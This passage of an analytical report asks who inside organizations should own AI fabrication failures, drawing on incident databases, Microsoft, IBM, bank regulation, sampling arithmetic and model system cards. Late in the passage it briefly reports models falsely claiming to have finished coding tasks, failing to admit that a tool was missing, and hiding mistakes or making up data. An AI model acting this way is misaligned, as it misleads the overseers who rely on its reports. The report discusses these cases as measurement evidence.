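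The researchers also compared eight language models with the consensus. Four of the models agreed with it on EU risk level less than chance would predict. After the team clarified the instructions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the agreement between the two reviewers on all five schemes. The result is encouraging for anyone with thousands of reports to sort, but the team improved the instructions using the same ten incidents on which it tested them. The reviewers' agreement on severity was also low, which made it easy to match.

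The team plans a larger study, with some incidents held back for testing, and intends to reclassify the whole database with the new model and instructions. Reclassification could change the published trends even without new incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository already advises readers to treat patterns in the data as indicative, because reporting is voluntary and some classifications are probably wrong.

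An easy improvement would be to let reviewers assign an incident to more than one category. The researchers suggest scoring how relevant each category is, so that an invented refund rule might score highly for both false information and lack of capability. Some apparent disagreement between reviewers may come from their noticing different true things about the same event.

### What press reports leave out

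Better labels would not supply facts that journalists never had, the most important of which is usually how many times people used the system. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a count of incidents mixes together how readily people report them, how widely people use the technology and how often its use causes harm. It recommends starting with a precise question about who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period.

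Researchers studied conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They counted a reply as harmful if it encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, an apparent sixfold increase. The researchers used survey data, traffic figures and OpenAI's statistics to estimate that there were about 2.4 million harmful replies in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. But the number of such conversations grew from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a harmful reply fell from 60% to about 33%.

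All three comparisons are useful. The press record grew sixfold, the estimated harm grew by two-thirds, and the estimated risk per conversation fell by almost half. The estimates are shaky because the researchers had to assume that other companies' chatbots behaved like OpenAI's. Their simulation gave 59% weight to the conclusion that use was growing while each use became less harmful, and 32% to the possibility that the trend was unclear.

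A press-based database can supply a minimum count of harms, but for fabrications that minimum is very low. The assistant that invents 20,000 policies a month might produce one news story in a year, and the story would probably be about the customer who went to court. Mengesha and colleagues note that news-based databases favor sudden, dramatic events reported in English. Such databases are therefore likely to miss a small overcharge that customers never notice.

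Paeth and colleagues point out that when millions of people use a language model, even a small chance of hallucination can affect thousands of them, and a database would fill up if it gave each case a separate entry. The AI Incident Database instead classes an event as a "variant" of a known incident if it has the same cause, a similar harm and the same system. This works well for a company that has its own logs, but an editor working from news reports often can't tell whether two wrong answers had the same cause.

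The cause is often missing because journalists don't know it either. GMF's annotators can label a cause "potential", but they can't learn from news reports whether a page was missing from Air Canada's policy files. Automatic grouping is a poor substitute for knowing the cause. The database's text-matching feature lists a fatal Uber crash and a collection of Tesla Autopilot crashes as similar to the Air Canada case. Human editors made a better match in 2026, when they linked it to a Toronto BMW dealership whose chatbot had reportedly made a customer a mistaken buyback offer, but the two chatbots may have failed for unrelated reasons.

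Information about repairs is even harder to find. The Air Canada record has a "Responded" tag, but none of its fields shows whether the airline corrected the chatbot or checked its other answers. Formal reports can have the same gap. The European Commission's template has a field for an incident's end date, which Sidhu and colleagues note could mean the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Those dates might be months apart for an invented refund policy, because the airline could refund one passenger and leave the same wrong answer on its website for the next. Anyone who wants to know whether a failure ended therefore needs the company's own test records.

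## Who owns the failure inside a company

A company that receives a complaint has to assign it to someone, unlike an incident database, which can list a failure without an owner. The first premise of the argument against ethics review is that the failure's category determines who that person is. Company and regulatory rules can be used to partly test this premise, because many of them specify who may stop a release, who must repair a system and who is told about its errors. These rules describe how work is supposed to flow, and practice may differ.

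Suppose four organizations run the customer-service assistant that invents a policy in 2% of its answers, and each gets the letter about the 60-day refund window. The first has a responsible-AI office like Microsoft's, the second has an ethics board like IBM's, the third is a bank with independent model validators, and the fourth leaves the assistant to on-call engineers.

### A responsible-AI office

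Microsoft files reliability under ethics. "Reliability and safety" is one of its six AI principles, alongside fairness and privacy, and its Responsible AI Standard turns these principles into requirements for product teams. The version released in June 2022 (Microsoft, 2022) is no longer current, but it shows in detail how such an arrangement can work.

The standard's requirements were, in substance, quality assurance. Before release, a product team had to write down an acceptable error rate, test the system against it and work on any failures. If the system still missed the target, the team had to reconsider the system's purpose. The team also had to plan for failures that nobody had predicted, including how long it would take to turn off a feature or roll back the whole system. The standard recommended failure mode and effects analysis, the aerospace method that Raji and colleagues wanted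 AI developers to borrow.

The product team also received the complaints. It had to give customers a way to report failures and have a process for reproducing them. It escalated high-priority and unresolved issues to the Office of Responsible AI. That office had a bigger role in "Sensitive Uses", such as systems that could affect someone's access to credit or a job. If a Sensitive Use needed stricter quality controls and the system could not meet them, the office decided how to proceed. For other systems, a team that missed its targets consulted the reviewers named in its impact assessment.

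The refund letter would therefore have gone to the product team, although the whole document is about responsible AI. A complaint about a bot called "Sam" would have come under a different goal, telling people they are dealing with an AI, but the same team would have had to fix it, so swapping the two labels would not have changed the owner. A different use might have changed it. If the assistant had told people whether they qualified for a loan, the Office of Responsible AI would probably have been involved from the start.

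Microsoft has since rebuilt the standard. The company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes separate chapters for developing and deploying AI, with core requirements for everyone and extra ones for cases such as agents. Central reviewers check whether teams have dealt with the risks before release. The top body is a Responsible AI Council led by president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott. Its members are vice presidents from every part of the business, including engineering, so some presumably control the budgets that pay for repairs.

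An outsider who reports a problem might reach the security staff first. Microsoft counted more than 11,000 submissions to its Security Response Center in 2025, but that figure appears in a passage about misuse and doesn't show how many submissions concerned fabrications.

Ownership also depends on what the customer bought. For a finished product such as Copilot, Microsoft takes operational responsibility for the full application. For Azure AI, where customers build their own systems, it shares responsibility with them for the model's design, tuning and integration. An airline that builds its assistant on Azure would probably have to write the missing refund page itself.

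### An ethics board beside the engineers

IBM has an AI Ethics Board of senior people from across the company. Trained contacts in the business units review projects and pass the difficult ones to the board. IBM lists robustness among its "pillars of trust", along with fairness, transparency, explainability and privacy. Someone who had read only that list might expect the board to deal with fabrications.

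*Can we trust the machines?*, an article by Brodsky on IBM's own website, suggests otherwise. In it, Brodsky interviews Pin-Yu Chen, an IBM research scientist who describes reliability as a key engineering challenge. Chen's group tests models until they fail and records how and why. It also contributes to IBM's AI risk atlas, a catalogue of technical risks that includes hallucination. The atlas covers bias and privacy too, so IBM's engineers track some plainly ethical problems as well. The article does not mention the ethics board.

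A likely explanation is that the board considers whether IBM should take on a project, while engineers deal with how often the system is wrong. An interview with one researcher is weak evidence for that division of work, though, and Chen's group studies models in general. If a client's chatbot invented a refund rule, the business unit that sold or built the chatbot would probably have to fix it.

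### Model risk management in banks

Banks had to decide who was responsible for faulty models long before chatbots became common. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published guidance known as SR 11-7. It covered quantitative models, such as those that estimate how many borrowers will default.

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) divided responsibility for model risk among three roles. Model owners, usually in the business unit that used the model, were ultimately accountable for its use and performance. Control staff measured the risk, set limits and arranged independent validation, and internal auditors checked that the others had done their jobs. When validators found a problem, control staff were to tell the people concerned, including senior management,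 and attach a plan for corrective action. Control staff also "should have the authority to restrict the use of models".

Suppose a validator finds that a model predicts a 2% default rate on small-business loans when the real rate is 4%. Control staff can stop the bank from using the model for new loans, and the business unit has to get it fixed, presumably at its own expense since it carries the risk. But the unit can't decide on its own that the model is good enough. The failure comes close to having a proper owner, and someone else can check the owner's work.

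On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new version keeps "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts with enough standing to get things changed, and advises banks to make clear who is responsible for each activity. But it drops the model owner as a named role, along with the sentence about authority to restrict use. Examiners won't criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law.

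The definition of model risk has also narrowed. In 2011 it meant the potential for "adverse consequences" from wrong or misused output, and it now means adverse financial consequences. If a bank's AI assistant wrongly tells customers that they can't get a fee back, and none of them complains, the bank may lose nothing, so the error may not count as model risk.

The new guidance does not cover that assistant in any case. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes simple rule-based software, so if a bank had run Air Canada's chatbot, the guidance would not have covered it whether a language model had produced the wrong answer or an employee had typed it into a script. Excluding generative and agentic AI probably changes less than it seems to, because the 2011 definition of a model required quantitative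 output, which a paragraph about refunds is not. Banks could still apply the same methods voluntarily, and the 2011 text had called for rigorous controls on more qualitative tools.

The gap lasted less than seven months. In November 2026 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for "super intelligence", the government's new name for AI. It applies mostly to generative and agentic systems and explicitly covers customer service. Examiners should assess AI under existing risk categories, not as a separate one, so they would place an invented refund rule under a heading such as operational or compliance risk. The framework also bases the level of control on the consequences of a failure and gives little weight to how sophisticated the technology is. A simple scripted agent that can move money may need tighter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos.

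The OCC's framework allows banks to name owners but does not require it. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may name accountable executives and an owner for each use, give someone authority to approve a system at important stages, and report incidents and customer remediation internally. The law firm adds that none of this sets expectations for banks.

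Examiners can still influence banks by asking questions. Tolomia (2026) reported in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were already asking about AI governance, vendors and kill switches in routine examinations. A bank that has to describe its kill switch will probably also have to decide who may use it.

### Engineers on call

At many software companies, the team that runs a service is responsible for fixing it when it fails. Engineers take turns being on call, and an automatic alert wakes the one on duty if the service breaks at night. Google's *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) includes a sample policy for when such a team must stop releasing new features.

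The policy relies on an "error budget", the number of failures that a service may have in a given period. If the assistant's limit is one invented policy per 1,000 answers and it gives a million answers a month, its monthly budget is 1,000 inventions. If it invents a policy in 2% of answers, it uses up that budget in about a day and a half. Under Google's sample policy, the team must then halt all releases except urgent fixes and security patches until the service is back within its limit. If people disagree about the calculation or what to do, the chief technology officer decides.

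Here the repair takes up the team's own time, since engineers who are fixing the assistant can't build new features. That gives them a good reason to prevent failures, but it may also tempt them to argue for a looser limit.

The bigger problem is that the on-call engineer may not be alerted at all. Ordinary monitoring detects when a service crashes or slows down, but not when an assistant invents a refund rule in half a second and states it in perfect English. Unless somebody samples the answers, the on-call team will learn of the problem from the customer's letter, and only if a clerk knows to send it to them.

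| Arrangement | Who may stop a release | Who pays for the fix | Who receives a report of fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible-AI office (Microsoft, 2022 rules) | The Office of Responsible AI decides on some Sensitive Uses; other teams consult their reviewers | Probably the product team | The product team, then the office if the issue is urgent or unresolved |
| Ethics board (IBM) | The board reviews projects sent to it; its power over a product already in use is unclear | Probably the business unit | Probably the business unit |
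| Bank model, 2011 guidance | Control staff can restrict use | Probably the business unit | The model owner and senior management |
| Bank assistant using generative AI, 2026 | Whoever the bank gives approval authority | The bank decides | The bank decides; the OCC suggests internal reporting of incidents |
| Engineers on call (Google's sample policy) | The team must stop when it exceeds the error budget; the chief technology officer settles disputes | The team, in delayed features | The engineer on call, if someone or something raises an alert |

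In most of these arrangements, the organization chooses the owner before anything goes wrong, by classifying the system. Microsoft asked whether the use was sensitive, and bank regulators ask whether the software is a model. It is therefore plausible that a system's category decides who owns its failures, but these documents give little support for the premise that a failure's category does. The label on a complaint probably matters most to the clerk who decides where to send it.

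### What staff told interviewers

Three interview studies from 2021 to 2023 describe how responsible-AI work went in practice. They predate generative AI in most companies' products, so they are better read as history than as a guide to current practice.

For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) held semi-structured interviews with 26 practitioners from 19 organizations on four continents. Many described companies that acted only after outside pressure, such as bad press, and that had not clearly assigned responsibilities. If a company works like that, it quickly makes someone responsible for a fabrication that reaches a newspaper, but may not make anyone responsible for the many that don't.

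Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, a study of technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organized around product launches. They found ethics hard to express in the metrics that companies reward, and frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships they depended on. Raising a problem could be personally risky, especially for people from marginalized backgrounds.

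This is the best support for the claim that ethics review gives a failure a weaker owner, but it covers only half of the comparison. The researchers did not follow quality engineers through the same launches, and those engineers may face the same pressure when they want to delay a release. Invented policies are also easier to count than most ethical concerns, so an ethics worker who presented a failure rate at the meeting might have been more persuasive than one who appealed to a principle.

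Engineers did not necessarily handle the problems that ethics staff could not. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, academia and open-source projects. Many did not think it was their job, or within their power, to answer the questions in responsible-AI guidelines. They built one component and expected the people who worked before or after them to deal with the harm. The engineer who maintains the assistant's search function could say the same about a missing refund page, whether it was filed as an ethics problem or a reliability failure.

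All three studies rely on what people said about their own work, and people who agree to talk about responsible AI may be unusually frustrated or committed. None of the researchers sent similar failures through two departments, so the interviews can't separate the effect of labeling a failure an ethics problem from the effect of working at a company in a hurry.

### Who oversees AI

Surveys cover oversight at a much higher level. McKinsey's *The State of AI* (2025) drew on a July 2024 survey of 1,491 people. Among those whose organizations used AI, 28% said the chief executive oversaw AI governance and 17% said the board did. On average, they named two leaders.

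A chief executive has the authority and budget to fix an assistant, but is unlikely to read the complaint. When two leaders share responsibility, each may expect the other to act. The survey shows who is responsible for AI in general, but not who must find out why an assistant promised a 60-day refund.

In *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, Thompson described an MIT project that found 13,000 public documents on AI from more than 150 companies, including annual reports, web pages and responsible-AI policies. Researchers narrowed these to between one and 16 documents per company that dealt with AI risks, then recorded which of the 24 risks in MIT's taxonomy each company had responded to.

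The findings by sector were still preliminary, and Thompson's team was asking the companies to check them. Even final figures would have limited use here, because they would show whether a company mentions a risk in public, not who repairs a failure. Thompson listed organizations' private practices as a gap and proposed a survey to fill it.

### When companies cut ethics teams

Layoffs are another way to test who owns reliability. If an ethics team really owns it, failures should become more common, or stay unresolved longer, after the team is laid off.

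In March 2023 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team. The team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. It had about 30 members in 2020 and seven after a reorganization in October 2022. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which wrote the rules.

Reliability still had an owner on paper after the cut. The 2022 standard had made product teams responsible for the error rates, the rollback plans and the customer reports, and those duties did not depend on the ethics and society team. But product teams lost colleagues who could explain what the rules meant for a particular design, and they may have followed the rules less well as a result.

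Meta broke up its Responsible AI team later in 2023 and moved most of its members to the group building generative AI products. The move could have improved reliability by having people who worried about failures work alongside the people who could fix them. It could also have made the transferred staff less willing to object to a launch.

Neither company appears to have published failure rates from before and after the change. Such figures would be hard to interpret because both companies were releasing new generative products at the time. The layoffs show that a company can cut an ethics team quickly, though it can do the same to a quality team. If only the ethics team was tracking a failure, nobody may be tracking it after the team is gone.

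### Competition for a committee's time

Sending cases of fabrication to an ethics committee might also harm people who have nothing to do with the assistant. The committee has limited time, and reviewing many refund complaints could delay a case about discrimination or surveillance.

Suppose a committee has 40 hours a month. It usually receives six discrimination or surveillance cases, which take four hours each and leave 16 hours for other work. Complaints about invented policies take half an hour each, so the committee can handle 32 of them. If the clerk forwards 60, the committee is 14 hours short.

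Who waits depends on how the chair sorts the cases. If the committee takes them in order of arrival, a job applicant whom an algorithm rejected may wait an extra month because 60 airline customers wrote in first. If it takes the most serious cases first, only the refund complaints wait. If someone notices that all 60 complaints concern one failure, the committee can spend four hours on them together and finish with time to spare.

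Nobody appears to have measured whether this kind of crowding-out happens, but Microsoft's workload shows that the question matters in a large company. From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft carried out nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features, or about ten every working day, and more than 450 reviews of Sensitive Uses. More than 30% of the Sensitive Uses involved AI agents, and nearly 30% were custom systems for customers. Those shares describe the technology and the buyer, but detecting crowding-out would require knowing what problem each case raised, when it arrived and how many hours it took.

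The separate track for Sensitive Uses is a sensible safeguard because a surveillance product doesn't have to wait for review behind a chatbot feature. Many reliability cases might even help an ethics office if they persuaded managers to hire more staff. The risk of delay is greatest for a small committee that has a fixed schedule and no one to screen incoming cases.

### Independence and the power to stop a launch

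A good argument for ethics review is that an ethics body can refuse a launch if it reports to someone other than the executive who wants it. A quality team usually works for that executive, so it may agree to release an assistant even when it knows that the assistant invents policies in 2% of its answers.

The Federal Reserve and OCC, which regulate banks, warned of the same danger in 2011. They said that people who use a model may challenge it only weakly when changing it would be expensive, and are less likely to question results that favor them. Suppose half of the assistant's 20,000 monthly inventions promise customers too much and half promise too little. A manager will probably want the overpromises fixed because they cost the company money. The underpromises save money, and most of the customers never find out. A team judged on costs has little reason to look for them, whereas an independent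 reviewer would count both.

In 2019 the outside ethics board of Axon, which makes body cameras and Tasers for police, concluded that face recognition was "not currently reliable enough to ethically justify its use" on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it for that purpose at the time. The board combined a technical judgment about accuracy with an ethical one about what police could do with a wrong match. A quality team could have supplied the error rate but might not have been free to conclude that the company should drop the product.

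The same board's influence later proved fragile. In 2022 a majority of its members voted against even a limited trial of drones carrying Tasers. The board was independent but could only advise, and after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans for such drones anyway. The company paused the project only after nine board members resigned.

Independence and the power to stop a launch are separate, and a team can have either without being called an ethics team. The 2011 bank guidance was meant to give technical staff both. It called for separation from the developers, pay that rewarded honest criticism, enough skill to understand the model, and explicit authority. A company could do the same for its assistant by having testers report to a risk officer who can block the release.

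Many companies have no such officer. Where the ethics office is the only group independent of the people who want to launch, taking reliability away from it would leave nobody able to block a launch over reliability problems. That is a strong reason to keep ethics review involved in release decisions, even if engineers handle the repairs.

### How many companies do this

A company can talk about reliability in ethical terms without sending any failures to ethics review. Microsoft's 2022 standard, for example, put reliability under an ethical heading, but its methods came from quality assurance and the product team did most of the work. IBM lists robustness as a pillar of trust while its researchers treat hallucination as an engineering problem. The drawbacks of ethics review would mainly affect a company that lets an ethics committee open, judge and close an ordinary fabrication case by itself.

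Neither Microsoft's nor IBM's documents describe that as the normal procedure, and the bank guidance does not suggest it. It may be more common in organizations that buy AI without employing people who can test it, such as a hospital or a small charity, which might already have an ethics committee but no software quality team. McKinsey's survey and MIT's review of public documents can't confirm this, because neither followed individual complaints. No one seems to know how many organizations handle fabrications this way. Researchers could find out by asking a random sample of organizations to trace their last ten fabrication reports to the person who closed each one.

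## What gets measured

According to the argument against ethics review, whoever handles a failure decides what gets measured, so an ethics committee would record judgments while a quality team would calculate a failure rate. This is a plausible description of each group's habits, but it fits the big AI developers less well because some of them measure fabrication under clearly ethical headings.

### Two records of the same month

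Suppose the responsible-AI office and the quality team both spend March on the customer-service assistant. Their records might look like this:

| Ethics review | Quality assurance |
|---|---|
| Cases reviewed: 12 complaints, 10 closed | Failure rate: 2%, from 20 invented policies in 1,000 sampled answers |
| Principles met: fairness and privacy yes, honesty no | Severity: 15 low, 4 medium, 1 high |
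| Approval: continued use, with three conditions | Time to detection: two days after a price change set off new inventions |
| Conditions completed: three of three | Recurrence: 6 of the 20 had a cause that engineers thought they had removed |

The office could get every entry right and still not know whether the assistant was improving. If complaints fall to six in April, the assistant may be inventing fewer policies, or customers may have given up complaining.

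There is little evidence about what ethics committees record. One public example is Microsoft's yearly count of pre-release reviews, which measures the reviewers' workload rather than how often the products fail. But the company's 2022 rules also called for error rates, so it may have measured failures too.

Engineers have more settled ways of measuring failures. In Orthogonal Defect Classification, an established method for ordinary software, they record each defect's type, trigger and severity, and which quality of the product it damaged. For reliability, the measures include the number of defects and the mean time between failures. Alannsary (2025), in *A Defect Classification Framework for AI-Based Software Systems (AIODC)*, adapts the method to AI. Engineers using the adapted method also record whether a defect lies in the data, in the model's training ("Learning"), in its inference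 or decisions ("Thinking"), or in none of these. A fifth level of severity, "Catastrophic", covers defects with a significant risk of irreversible damage in critical uses.

An assistant that answers when no policy applies would have a Thinking defect. A page missing from the policy library is harder to classify, because the Data category covers training and testing data, and an assistant may consult the library only when a customer asks a question. Alannsary tried the scheme on 42 real defects in Keras, a software library for building neural networks. Learning defects were the most common and tended to be severe, while Thinking defects mainly affected trustworthiness and accuracy. Because these were bugs in a programming tool, the test shows that the categories are usable, but not that they work for classifying fabrications.

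The 42 defects also have no denominator, which is a weakness they share with counts of incidents from the press. A bug tracker with 20 entries for invented policies is no better than an ethics file with 20 complaints if nobody knows how many answers the assistant gave. Filling in the severity column also requires judgments about harm. Alannsary's rules consider where people use the system, what the defect could cause and whether anyone could reverse the effects. An ethics reviewer might answer those questions better than an engineer.

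### How many answers to read

An ethics panel that wants to check the assistant for itself might read 20 answers. If the assistant invents a policy in 2% of answers, misleading 20,000 customers a month, the chance that the panel sees no invented policy is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

The general formula is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the failure rate and n is the number of answers. It gives the sample that each of these purposes needs:

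| Purpose | Answers to read |
|---|---|
| A 50% chance of seeing at least one failure, if the rate is 2% | 35 |
| A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, if the rate is 2% | 149 |
| Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% | 299, with no failures |
| Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% | 2,995, with no failures |

"With 95% confidence" means that if the true failure rate were 1% or more, a run of 299 clean answers would happen less than 5% of the time. Even an assistant with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would produce 299 clean answers only about 22% of the time. Analysts who read 473 answers can allow one failure and still reach the same conclusion.

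All these figures depend on the answers being independent random samples. Analysts come close enough if they draw the answers at random from the month's log. A panel can't estimate a failure rate from complaint letters, which are almost all about failures, or from the product team's demonstration, which probably includes none. Asking a favorite question 20 times doesn't help much either, because the assistant may answer it correctly every time and fail on others.

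The figures are also correct only if readers recognize every invented policy. An invented policy looks like a real one, so somebody has to check each answer against the policy text. If readers overlook half of the inventions, they will notice failures in only 1% of answers and will need to read 299 answers instead of 149 for a 95% chance of catching one.

Reading 299 answers at two minutes each takes about ten hours, and reading 2,995 takes about a hundred. A committee with 40 hours a month could read the smaller sample in about a quarter of that time, but it couldn't finish the larger one in a month. It could also ask analysts to read the answers, which would take them the same number of hours whichever office asked. Finding 20 out of 20 answers acceptable would not be enough for the committee to conclude that the assistant is reliable.

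Small samples are more useful when analysts take them often. At the 2% rate, analysts who check 50 random answers a day have a 64% chance of finding an invention each day, and on average they would find one within two days. A committee that meets monthly and waits for letters may take weeks to find one.

### Invented software packages

Programmers build software partly from packages that other people have published. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, which wastes the programmer's time and creates a security risk. The open-source testing tool garak has a set of tests for this problem. Its documentation explains that an attacker can register the invented name and publish malicious code under it, which the next programmer who follows the model's advice then installs.

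AVID (2026) records one such test from March, in which Google's small open model gemma-3n-E4B-it wrote code in Rust. It passed 226 of 240 tests, and the record shows this score of 94.2% beside a green circle. The model failed the other 14, or 5.8%. The record gives no confidence interval, but the standard calculation for 240 independent tests puts the true failure rate between about 3.5% and 9.6%.

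Whether that deserves a green circle depends on the use. If the errors were independent, a programmer who asked for 20 pieces of code would have about a 70% chance of getting at least one invented package. This might be a nuisance in a student's exercise, but a bank would probably want to check every package name automatically.

The interval may also be too narrow, because the 240 tests may not be independent. The record doesn't include how they were chosen. If they were 24 prompts with ten answers each, and errors on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.3, the 240 answers would carry about as much information as 65 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 2% to 14%.

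AVID's own category fields, which would place the failure under security, ethics or performance, are blank. The count of 14 failures doesn't depend on that classification, or on Garak's own tags for the test, which cover both security and quality.

### Right once and right every time

Engineers can also choose a number that makes a model look steadier than it is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times without tools.

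Developers usually report single-try accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. Kelly and colleagues added a stricter score. The model answers each of the four questions in a family six times, and the score is the chance that four answers drawn at random for each question, 16 in total, are all correct. Suppose a model always answers three of the questions correctly but gets the fourth wrong once. Its single-try accuracy is 23 out of 24, or about 96%. But only five of the 15 ways to draw four answers to the fourth question exclude the wrong one, so its strict score is about 33%.

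| Model | Single-try accuracy | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by less than seven percentage points on a single try and by more than 29 when every answer must be right. The larger gap matters to a company whose assistant answers the same refund question thousands of times a month in slightly different words.

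The strict scores are still higher than they would be if errors fell at random. With random errors, GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8% success rate would produce 16 correct answers in a row only about 70% of the time. It did much better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions, which it got wrong almost every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right.

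The assistant's consistent and intermittent errors call for different tests. An engineer can reproduce an error in a minute if the assistant makes it every time, perhaps because a policy page is missing. But if the assistant gets a question wrong one time in six, an engineer who tries the customer's question once will probably see a correct answer and may close the complaint.

The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these scores are not failure rates for ordinary use. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, and in about 8% the model accepted a false premise or answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, so most of the errors aren't fabrications. People make this second kind of mistake too. When the researchers asked four people about an event that had never happened, three named a real treaty.

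Scores also depend on the model's settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5's strict score was 35.3% at low reasoning effort and 67.6% at high effort, which uses more computing before the model answers. An airline that runs its assistant at low effort can't rely on a score measured at high effort.

### Where developers report fabrication

If filing a failure under ethics prevented developers from measuring it, the effect should be visible in their system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. The three largest US developers put fabrication in different sections of these documents.

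OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives "Hallucinations" its own chapter, between those on health and alignment. The alignment chapter covers whether a model follows its developers' intentions and respects limits. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for GPT-6.1 Terra, keeps that order. For the Astra chapter, OpenAI collected conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, then measured how often Astra made any error in them and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the rates appear only in a chart. OpenAI warns against reading them as rates for ordinary use, because it chose conversations in which errors were especially likely.

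OpenAI classifies a related kind of false statement under alignment, but still measures how often it occurs. In coding tasks designed to tempt the model, GPT-5.6 Sol falsely reported finishing the work four times as often as Astra. In another test, the task needed a search tool that wasn't available, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed to admit this ten times as often as Astra. An airline would also need the actual rates, since a fourfold difference could mean 40% against 10% or 0.4% against 0.1%.

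OpenAI's marketing uses a third category. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* lists "Factuality" with coding and computer use as something the models do well.

OpenAI also publishes individual cases, much as an ethics office might. Constantin (2026) reported in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* that the company disclosed six cases in September 2026 in which models hid mistakes or made up data. Six cases can't establish a failure rate, but unlike a rate, they can show how a failure unfolded.

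Of the three, Anthropic relies most on ethical language. In the Claude Sonnet 5 system card, it reports on hallucination alongside sycophancy in the alignment assessment and finds both "markedly improved" since the previous Sonnet. In the Claude Mythos Preview system card, it treated hallucination as a matter of honesty. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of that card, honesty includes asserting only what the model believes, expressing appropriate uncertainty and not creating false impressions.

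Anthropic uses the word "honesty" but still measures reliability. Its card for Claude Mythos 5.1 compares how often the model, when it can't look anything up, answers factual questions correctly, answers them incorrectly and declines to answer. Those three counts are more useful than a single accuracy score to a company that wants to prevent a model from inventing policies.

Google reverses the pattern. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, a model card from May 2026, has a table of capability benchmarks but refers readers to an earlier model's card for known limitations. When Mashable asked why the Gemini cards lacked hallucination data, a Google spokesperson talked about measuring helpfulness, tone and sycophancy, and called work on factuality an ongoing scientific effort. The criticism may be out of date, since Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists several newer cards, including one for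 Gemini 4 Argon from October.

Google DeepMind (2025) reported factuality scores from its FACTS benchmarks in a December post under an ethical label, "Responsibility & Safety". Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 68.8%. But according to Mashable, Google left hallucination figures out of its technical cards.

The heading therefore predicts little about whether a large developer measures fabrication. This counts against the premise, at least in its strong form, that a problem assigned to an ethics team gets no measured failure rate. It is weaker evidence about airlines or hospitals. AI developers employ many people to test models, and these testers can give the alignment or responsibility staff all the results they want, whereas a hospital's ethics committee may have nobody to ask. The cards also show only what companies chose to publish, and Google may well have measured more than it disclosed.

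### Numbers that are hard to use

A buyer may not learn what they need from a published error rate, partly because developers count different things. Aigazine, summarizing OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking made incorrect claims 0.8% of the time, but that 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. The two figures are compatible because a response usually contains several claims. If a response made seven claims, each with an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, it would have about a 5.5% chance of containing an error. A vendor might quote the smaller figure, but the larger one is closer to the risk for a customer who acts on the whole answer.

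Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the GPT-6 Astra card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. Without those details, a quality team can't repeat a test on its own assistant and compare the results.

Classifying a failure as technical doesn't guarantee that anyone measures its rate either. In a pilot evaluation, NIST (2025) asked testers to make a travel-planning application confidently state false information, such as invented landmarks or driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. NIST scored this under validity and reliability, combining experts' labels with users' impressions into an index from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean more risk. One application scored 0.72 with prepared prompts, 2.36 with ordinary users and 2.88 with testers who were trying to break it. Its overall score was the worst of the three. The index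 helps find the conditions in which an application struggles, but nobody could use it to work out how many travelers would get a false route.

The pilot also shows how much judgment goes into a technical measurement. Annotators had to decide whether each application had broken its rules, such as the ban on false travel information. In the judgments that NIST labels "non-calibrated", they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times (15% of the total). The violation rate would be 40% if all the unclear cases were violations and 25% if none were.

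### When accuracy becomes the target

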